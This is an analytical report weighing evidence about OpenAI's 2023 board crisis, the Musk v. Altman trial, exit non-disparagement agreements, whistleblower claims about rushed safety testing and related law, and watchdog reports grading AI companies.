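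Lightcap told Murati the allegation about Y Combinator, Murati told Sutskever, and the directors read Sutskever's written account. Lightcap may have heard it from someone else. However, Murati was a direct witness when she described her own conversations with Altman. Her screenshots are better evidence than her memory alone, but she chose which ones to pass on, and the messages before or after a screenshot can change its meaning.

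Sutskever had some direct knowledge. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He knew firsthand what Altman had said to him, but unless he was present when Altman spoke to Pachocki, he had to rely on Pachocki's account of that conversation.

The allegation about the safety review would matter most to an auditor of OpenAI's safety practices. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board (DSB), which assesses models before release. Eddy asked whether the model had gone through the DSB, and Sutskever didn't know. He said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but had since realised that his knowledge was only second-hand. He called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

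In the memo he had suggested people for the directors to talk to. He did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he did not remember the directors discussing it. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His account agrees with WilmerHale's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry, but it is not fully independent support, because the firm had interviewed him and may have based the finding partly on what he said.

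Murati had also raised questions about Altman's management with the board herself. A director who heard a complaint from her and then read it in Sutskever's memo might have thought that two senior executives had each discovered the problem, when both accounts came from her and should have counted as one. The memo contained much less independent evidence than its length suggested. But not everything the directors believed depended on Murati, because they knew from their own dealings with Altman what he had told the board.

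WilmerHale was well placed to correct this fault because its lawyers could ask Lightcap, Kwon and Yoon what they remembered, read the messages around each screenshot and check whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. They may have done all of this, but OpenAI's summary doesn't show whether they did, so outsiders can't tell which of Murati's claims held up.

### Sutskever's interests and Amodei's notes

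Sutskever had reasons to criticise OpenAI and reasons to protect it. By his own account, he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. But he still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. When he admitted he had not checked his information, he damaged his credibility and helped the company he partly owned. He did not withdraw the allegations, however, and when asked, he said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view.

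Sutskever's lawyer would not let him state the value of the stake. The magistrate judge then ordered Sutskever to sit for a second deposition on the subject and to produce a separate memo he had written about Brockman, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Two weeks later, MLex (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had upheld the order for the memo. Sutskever could have refused to give the same information to a journalist or an evaluator such as METR.

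Eddy also asked about sympathies on the board. Sutskever recalled that in the days after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner had seemed the most supportive. He did not know which company had approached the other, and he had opposed the idea. Some weeks before the dismissal, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. If his memory is right, her view of the two companies may have influenced what she thought should happen to OpenAI, but it has much less bearing on whether Altman had misled the board.

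Some evidence about Altman may have come from people other than Murati and Sutskever. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 used Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI, where he led safety work. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

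If Amodei wrote the notes at the time and has not changed them, hindsight and his later position at Anthropic can't have shaped them. They may still be one-sided, because he was in conflict with OpenAI's leaders before he left. Sutskever's memo describes Amodei as wanting to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever testified that he felt overall that these conditions were unfair. Amodei had also left well before 2023, so his notes can't confirm what Altman told Murati or the board that year. They could support a broader claim that Altman had treated colleagues similarly for years.

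### The trial

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe".

Murati told the jurors in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk's lawyers also asked Altman about her complaint that he told different people opposite things. Her testimony was better evidence of her dealings with Altman than the memo was, because she spoke under oath and from her own experience. But it could not serve as a second source for allegations that Sutskever had taken from her.

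Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called Altman's pattern of deception (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). On its own, this testimony suggests a wider inquiry than the one he described in his deposition. He put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He may still have believed the allegations even though he had voted for Altman's return and said that he regretted the dismissal. In his deposition he recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and at the trial he said that he hadn't wanted OpenAI to be destroyed.

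Altman testified the next day. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He spoke of "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had removed him and said he had not known of some of the accusations. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so", according to Deutsche Welle's Hairsine. Even if he did not intend to deceive the directors, they may have received wrong or incomplete information. An auditor would try to establish whether they had from board papers and emails.

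On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, the court made no finding on whether Altman misled the board in 2023, though much of the three weeks of testimony was about his honesty. WilmerHale may have reached a conclusion on that question two years earlier, but OpenAI has not published one.

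## OpenAI's exit agreements and the claims of staff who left in 2024

In the months after WilmerHale finished its review, several safety researchers left OpenAI, including Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control AI systems far more advanced than today's. Most said little in public about why they left. Reporters soon found that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, which may explain their silence.

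By July 2024, former employees and anonymous sources had made accusations about that promise, a test of GPT-4 in India, and the safety testing of a newer model, GPT-4o. Journalists could check the accusation about the promise against signed documents. Microsoft flatly denied the one about the test in India. OpenAI disputed the one about GPT-4o, although its account matched the accusers' on most of the facts.

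### What the exit papers said

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn in stages. Once it has "vested", employees generally think of it as theirs, like salary they have already received. In its first report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Vox said that the exit agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity.

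Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Because he had not signed, he could tell people that the agreement existed, though he was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined.

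Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed that spring, also refused to sign the exit agreement. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, says close to $1 million in equity was at stake. But Aschenbrenner's equity had not vested, so OpenAI was offering him something new in return for his silence, whereas it was threatening to take equity that Kokotajlo had already earned.

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the exit papers should not have contained a provision for doing so, and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

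| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
| Non-disparagement and confidentiality agreement | Leavers promised silence in return for equity they had already earned | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation papers of the company that handles equity, April 2023 | The same 60-day condition, power to reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and full discretion over who could sell | Sam Altman |

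The documents prove that the clauses existed, which Altman had already admitted. They also prove that he signed papers containing them, but not that he read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the leak suggested that Altman did know about the clauses. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked whether his signature contradicted his statement. Emails between Altman and the lawyers who drafted the papers might show whether he knew.

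Kwon's message shows that some of OpenAI's managers knew about the provision before Vox reported it. In an email that spring, an OpenAI representative gave a departing employee seven days to sign and refused a request for another week. If investigators had the exact dates of this email and of Kwon's discovery, they could tell whether the company kept pressing departing employees to sign after it noticed the problem.

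Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity may well be true, and nothing Vox published contradicts it. But the company could also put pressure on people by restricting their ability to sell their shares. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could generally sell only when the company organised a sale. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI told him that it would exclude him from future sales, which meant he might never have been able to turn the equity he kept into money.

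OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price as others. CNBC later reported that in at least two sales former employees could sell at most $2 million, compared with $10 million for current staff. Both statements can be true, because people can be offered the same price but have different limits on how much they can sell.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

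The releases varied in wording. William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, received an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, a statement that leaves the contract in place. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a clearer email that released him from the clause. He said nothing in public at first because he thought he still could not reveal that the agreement existed, but OpenAI gave him permission when he asked.

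The number of people OpenAI released is hard to establish, partly because others may have hesitated for the same reason. AIWI found five who had said publicly that they were released, and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox reports, was confident that OpenAI had released most of them. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her earlier all told her they had been released, and she saw no reason for OpenAI to have singled them out.

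The clause may also have had less effect than the threat to people's equity suggests. Beth Barnes, who signed it and now runs METR, said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. In her experience, researchers hold back more because of confidentiality agreements, the informal power that AI companies have over their work, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. OpenAI's changes did not remove any of these reasons.

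Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. According to AIWI, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including the former OpenAI researchers Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI.

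The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to tell anyone. It asked them to accept four principles:

- They would not use contracts to prevent criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
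- They would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, said it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings, so safety staff would know less. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions even though they knew she might delay a release. Under the letter, staff would have to use an adequate anonymous process first if one existed, a condition Achiam's summary left out. The letter did not say who would decide whether the process was adequate.

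OpenAI answered that staff already had an anonymous hotline, question-and-answer sessions with the board and other ways to speak up. These channels were all internal, and the signatories wanted one outside the company. OpenAI also told Computer Weekly that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors (*AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 2024).

Another objection was that the signatories had offered few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one concrete complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, and said that such letters gave little idea of what safe development would involve. The signatories had explained in the letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies.

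That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't easily test it, because someone with a serious secret and someone with nothing to report would both stay silent. It also doesn't apply to everyone who signed. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought staff would need protection if that changed. The letter is therefore evidence that some employees felt unable to speak, but it is weak evidence of what they would have said.

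### The test in India

Platformer found only one concrete complaint, which came from Kokotajlo. He told the Times that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft tested this version in India in 2022, before GPT-4's public release, allegedly without waiting for approval from the deployment safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI.

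Platformer quotes Kokotajlo as reporting what colleagues believed. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. A reader in June 2024 had some reason to prefer Microsoft's categorical denial to a former employee's second-hand report. But a spokesman usually relies on what colleagues tell him, so Shaw may have been no better informed.

Some public evidence already showed that Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that Microsoft's Sydney chatbot had disturbed users months before its wide launch. A user in India had complained about it on a forum in November 2022. In Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft said that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, based on "earlier models". The complaint confirms that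 there was a test, but not which model produced the replies. Microsoft's statement describes how the tests began, so the company may have switched to GPT-4 later.

Microsoft eventually withdrew its denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says the company confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The newspaper places the confirmation after the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation but doesn't quote or date it, so the timing is uncertain. The admission is strong evidence because it contradicts Microsoft's earlier statement, and it shows that Kokotajlo's colleagues were right about which model Microsoft used.

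Madhyamam reports no such admission about the missing approval. Microsoft has said that the two companies set up the safety board's procedures in 2021 and that GPT-4 was reviewed, but this doesn't show whether the review came before or after the test in India. Microsoft might also have argued that a limited trial was not a release, although real users were talking to the model.

According to Madhyamam, The New Yorker drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews to report that the test bypassed the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, also testified at the Musk trial that test versions had launched in India without initial safety approval. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that she saw this as a sign that OpenAI was failing to uphold its safety processes. Her testimony was under oath, but it adds less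 if she heard about the missing approval only from the same colleagues as Kokotajlo did.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI was to blame. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, so the advice may have come from more junior staff. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". If these accounts are right, OpenAI was mainly at fault for how it responded, and an auditor would look for what its managers wrote to Microsoft after they found out.

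### The week of tests on GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the first major model to which the company applied its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by assisting with biological weapons. In an article carried by the Sun Journal, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date. The Post's three sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

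One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, answered that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

The Post also interviewed a representative of the team that ran the tests, who spoke anonymously too. He thought the work had been good enough but confirmed much of what the critics said:

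| Question | Critics in the Post's report | OpenAI's representative |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the tests take? | One week | One week |
| Was the schedule tight? | Yes, and staff complained | Yes, it was "squeezed" |
| Was a week enough? | The process failed | Yes, the team completed the tests |
| Should OpenAI do it this way again? | No | No, and it was rethinking its approach |

The length of the tests is not disputed, so it matters little whether the three sources had heard the figure from one another. Their independence would matter more for the Post's statement that "many employees" were dismayed, because three people from the same team might mainly know colleagues who agreed with them.

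The representative also gave details that weakened the critics' case. In April he and senior managers, including Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human testers in several cities. If the plan was real, OpenAI could organise a party without assuming that the newest version would pass, because it expected to launch one version or the other. The critics had also expected the model to pass.

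But he also said his team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. A team can finish every planned test and still leave reviewers too little time to notice a problem. To judge whether the week was enough, an outsider would need the original test plan, the results and the time the group received them. Knowing whether anyone could have delayed the launch if the results had been ambiguous would also help.

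The Post quoted two former employees by name, but neither confirmed what had happened that week. Saunders, who later testified to the Senate, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he left in February, before the tests. Leike, who resigned days after the launch, was judging the company's culture when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Their comments make it more plausible that the tests were rushed.

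A similar dispute followed over o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. Keegan, in *FT*, summarises a Financial Times report in which people close to the company complained that o3 did not get the six months of safety assessment that GPT-4 got. OpenAI said it needed less time because of efficiencies and automation. Again both sides agreed that testing had become shorter but disagreed about whether it had become worse, and the length of testing alone cannot show which side is right.

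### What former staff may lawfully disclose

No law required OpenAI to test GPT-4o for longer than a week. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protection does not cover such cases, because it applies to reports of illegal activity and many of the risks that concerned them were legal.

In July 2024, some OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally prevented staff from warning regulators. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects any individual, so it also covers former employees. AIWI found no public record of any action on the complaint.

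Newer laws deal with AI more directly, but differ in how they treat former employees.

| Law | Whom people may tell | Does it cover people who have left? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company | It refers to employees and does not mention former ones |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026 | The company, the competent authorities and, under strict conditions, the public | Yes, explicitly |
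| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Nobody yet, because Congress has not passed it | It would depend on the final text |

SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities, even if lawful, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. AIWI praises the act for shifting the burden of proof towards the employer.

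The act forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting in this way. A former safety researcher could argue that this applies to her exit agreement, since she was an employee when she learned the information and probably when she signed. The company could reply that she is no longer an employee. The wording allows both arguments, so relying on it without legal advice would be risky.

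The EU directive avoids this problem by covering information that people acquired in a job that has since ended. Former employees can go public if they have reported a breach and the authorities have not acted in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, so it does not cover reports of lawful practices that someone considers unsafe. It also works through member states' national laws, and may be of little use to someone who worked only in San Francisco.

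The American bill would make restrictive confidentiality agreements unenforceable against good-faith reports of AI risks, including security vulnerabilities. According to AIWI, it would also let whistleblowers go to federal court and claim double back pay. AIWI described the bill in 2026 as still moving through Congress. Back pay would help someone dismissed for speaking up, but it would do little for someone who had resigned a year earlier and whose former employer was now suing her.

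None of these laws clearly protects a former employee in the United States who tells a journalist or an evaluator such as METR about a rushed but lawful test. If the information is confidential, she has to rely on the company choosing not to sue.

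## Watchdog reports by campaigners and former staff of rival companies

Watchdog groups collected much of what OpenAI's former staff said publicly in 2024 and republished it in reports and scorecards. These groups usually have a position on AI before they begin. Some campaign for regulation, and some of their authors used to work at one AI company and now assess its competitors. When a group declares its position, readers at least know which way it leans, and the leaning matters less if they can check the claims themselves.

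### *The OpenAI Files*

Two American nonprofits that monitor technology companies, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025. OpenAI was then planning to restructure its business and remove the cap on what investors could earn, and both groups objected. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month on the report, according to Field's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The report, a website of more than 10,000 words, drew on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and news articles.

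The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) mentioned over 200 sources, including testimonies from "dozens of ex-employees". Field describes material that news outlets had already covered, and the site itself refers to "publicly documented concerns", although the press release's wording suggests dozens of interviews. iAfrica even reported that former employees had written the Files. A reader who saw a researcher's complaint in 2024 and again in the Files might have counted the same statement as two sources.

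The site labels its sources fairly well. Beside each quotation from a former employee, the opening page gives the person's role at OpenAI, roughly when they left, and where and when the words appeared. Jan Leike's remark about safety and "shiny products" came from his own post, so anyone can confirm that he wrote it. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever both doubted that Altman should lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). Their words came from a May 2025 article in The Atlantic reporting what they had said in 2023, but the labels give only the article's date.

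The labels don't show how each person knew what they said, either. Murati and Sutskever are presented as separate sources, but Sutskever testified that October that many of his allegations about Altman came from Murati. Johnston could not have known this in June. The labels also omit that Leike later joined Anthropic and that Murati and Sutskever each founded a competitor. All three made their remarks before starting those jobs, which counts in their favour, but readers would need the dates of both the remarks and the jobs to know that.

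Other critics were already working for a rival when they spoke. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was at Anthropic when he called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a declaration for Musk's lawsuit (Fortune, 2025). Markov said that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about the non-disparagement agreements, and was therefore probably lying to them about other important matters. Markov was an employee at the time and could know what Altman told staff, but the leaked documents don't establish whether Altman knew it was false. Markov's conclusion about other matters has even weaker support, and his job gives readers some reason to want evidence for it.

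The parts of the Files that are easiest to check rely on OpenAI's own words. One passage compares a 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI promised to put its mission ahead of investors' returns, with a December 2024 plan for a company that would balance the two. Readers can look up both, and can trace the claims about exit agreements to the documents that Vox published. Field notes that the researchers offered a best guess where they had to estimate, as with Altman's investments and OpenAI's corporate structure.

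Johnston told Field that the project was archival and that readers should draw their own conclusions. The press release was less careful. In it, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the research showed that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". Readers can verify that former directors accused him of this, but they can't verify from the Files that he did it. Neither WilmerHale's published findings nor the later trial settled the question.

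### Funding and the subpoenas

According to the Files, the project received no money or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest but doesn't identify who paid for the work. Readers also have to take the statement on trust, because outsiders can rarely prove that a payment never happened.

OpenAI declined to comment on the Files when The Verge asked. Later in 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas on X, saying that Encode had filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was behind such groups.

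Johnston replied that he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund the Midas Project. But he said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who had objected to part of the "Right to Warn" letter, also publicly criticised the subpoenas.

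OpenAI could reasonably ask about Musk's money, since he was suing the company, and readers of the Files would have wanted to know too. But a list of former employees could have exposed people who had talked despite a confidentiality agreement, and the prospect of such a list may discourage others from talking. The list would also have done little to help anyone check the Files, which rely mainly on published material.

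### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, publishes a scorecard, which requires more judgement than an archive. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. When the previous edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants", according to The American Bazaar.

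The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from companies' own publications, news reports and outside tests of their models. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains that suited their expertise. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. On a scale where A+ is 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI received failing grades.

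Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened their safety commitments. Readers can check this themselves by comparing the old and new versions of each company's policy. The grades are harder to check because the institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so nobody outside can recalculate the results or see how much the experts disagreed.

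The institute's campaigning also affects what it measures. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. If an expert weighted every indicator in that domain equally, these two would make up about 3% of a company's overall score. That is too little to explain the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's scores, but a company could reasonably object to losing any marks for declining to join a campaign.

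Missing information can lower a company's score more than that. The institute's staff, not the outside experts, rated whistleblowing policies on 29 features from 0 to 10, and gave 0 wherever they found no information. OpenAI averaged 5.4. It publishes its policy, so readers can check some of the marks. For example, the institute gave it 10 for protecting people who report breaches of safety commitments, and the policy does list "AI Safety Policy Violations" among its subjects. Google scored 5.6, but largely on its survey answers, because its full policy isn't public. DeepSeek scored 0, which may mean that it has no whistleblowing policy or only that it hasn't published one.

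The institute acknowledges most of this. It says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also warns that by focusing on what it can document, it may undervalue safety culture, the subject former employees raise most often.

### How insider reports affect the grades

Former employees' accounts enter the Index mainly through an indicator on reporting culture. For each company, the institute lists whistleblowing cases, disputes over exit agreements, leaks and departures connected to safety. The experts decide how much each case counts, without preset points from the institute. If they weighted all indicators in the governance domain equally, this one would make up about 4% of the overall score.

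Meta scored 4.7 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, not far behind the leaders. But the Index says that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling stopped her from promoting the book, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. Readers can verify that Meta enforced the agreement even if they believe nothing in her memoir.

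Other entries are less conclusive. The Index records that OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination, an accusation she has denied. The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but also with the reason OpenAI gave. The Index also lists a Google sales employee's claim that the company had retaliated against her, Google's denial, and a tribunal's decision to dismiss her claims. That dispute concerned a manager's sexual misconduct and was unrelated to AI safety.

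The institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. In its notes on good practice, it treats a low number of leaks as a sign that a company deals with problems internally. But staff may also be silent because they fear a lawsuit, or because few journalists cover the company. The institute also advises giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases, to reward companies that reform. This is fair to those companies, but it also halves the weight of an account that an exit agreement delayed for three years.

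The institute says it chose the graders for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which had received a subpoena from OpenAI and, in May 2026, signed a public letter criticising xAI. She may have graded both companies fairly, but readers can't check because individual grades are confidential.

They can work out how much her grades could have mattered. If only three experts graded each domain and Revanur gave xAI zero every time, removing her grades would raise xAI's score from 0.65 to about 0.98, still less than half of Google DeepMind's 2.01. One expert's hostility to xAI therefore can't explain most of the difference. The institute has also had a tie that could have favored xAI, since Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. Any sympathy this created for him didn't prevent xAI from falling from fourth place to seventh.

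### The letter to SpaceX investors

The letter that Encode signed raised financial as well as safety concerns. In May 2026, two former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits warned prospective investors of "unpriced risks" at xAI, WIRED reported. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired xAI in February and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The former employees were Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, and Page Hedley, a policy adviser who left in 2019. They had founded a nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, to assess AI companies' safety practices, and the letter was its first public action. The Midas Project also signed.

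They asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, to publish a safety and governance plan. They acknowledged that xAI had made some improvements, such as expanding an agreement that lets the government test its models before release. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED.

The table compares two claims from the letter with two that Hedley made in his interview with WIRED.

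| Claim | What a reader can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's safety incidents create legal risks (letter) | At least 37 US attorneys general wrote to xAI about sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok | How much the investigations will cost |
| Only "two or three" people worked on safety at xAI in January (letter) | The Washington Post reported the figure | Whether it is right, which xAI's staff records could show |
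| xAI has the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" (Hedley) | Policies and test results that companies publish | Work that companies keep private |
| Its incidents are "far out of proportion to its market share" (Hedley) | Press coverage of individual incidents | The comparison, without a count for each company |

SpaceX's own prospectus later supported the first claim. It warned that investigations into sexually abusive imagery could cause the company to lose access to some markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expected to lose those markets. But it gives readers a reason to believe the risk existed without relying on Adler or Hedley.

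It is much harder to show that investors had overlooked the risk. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion. Buyers may have ignored the letter, or read it and decided that the rest of the business was worth the price. Four days after the listing, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the filing had not mentioned the exodus of xAI's co-founders. This somewhat supports the letter's argument that investors needed to know more about xAI, though the group was complaining about a different omission.

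The Index supports Hedley's overall ranking, since xAI scored below OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in all six domains. But this support is only partly independent, because Encode's founder helped grade the companies and the experts received their evidence after the letter came out. The Index also contains an exception to Hedley's claim. xAI publishes the system prompts for Grok, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not. xAI began publishing them after unauthorised changes to the prompts. One of those changes led Grok to bring up "white genocide", which the letter cites against the company.

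### When the former employee is the judge

Adler is a witness to OpenAI's safety work before 2024, and an investigator can ask him what he saw, but he assesses xAI as an expert working from much the same public evidence as anyone else. His experience helps him judge whether three people could do the safety work that a frontier model needs, but it gives him no information about how many people xAI employs.

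Hedley compares OpenAI, which he knows partly from the inside but only up to 2019, with xAI, which he knows from the outside. He may therefore miss safety work that xAI never publicised, or judge OpenAI more harshly than an outsider would because he knows its faults. Former employees may also own shares in their old company, in which case a low rating for a competitor could benefit them. WIRED's article reports that private donors fund Guidelight, but it does not name them or say whether the founders still own OpenAI shares. Guidelight could answer both questions on its website.

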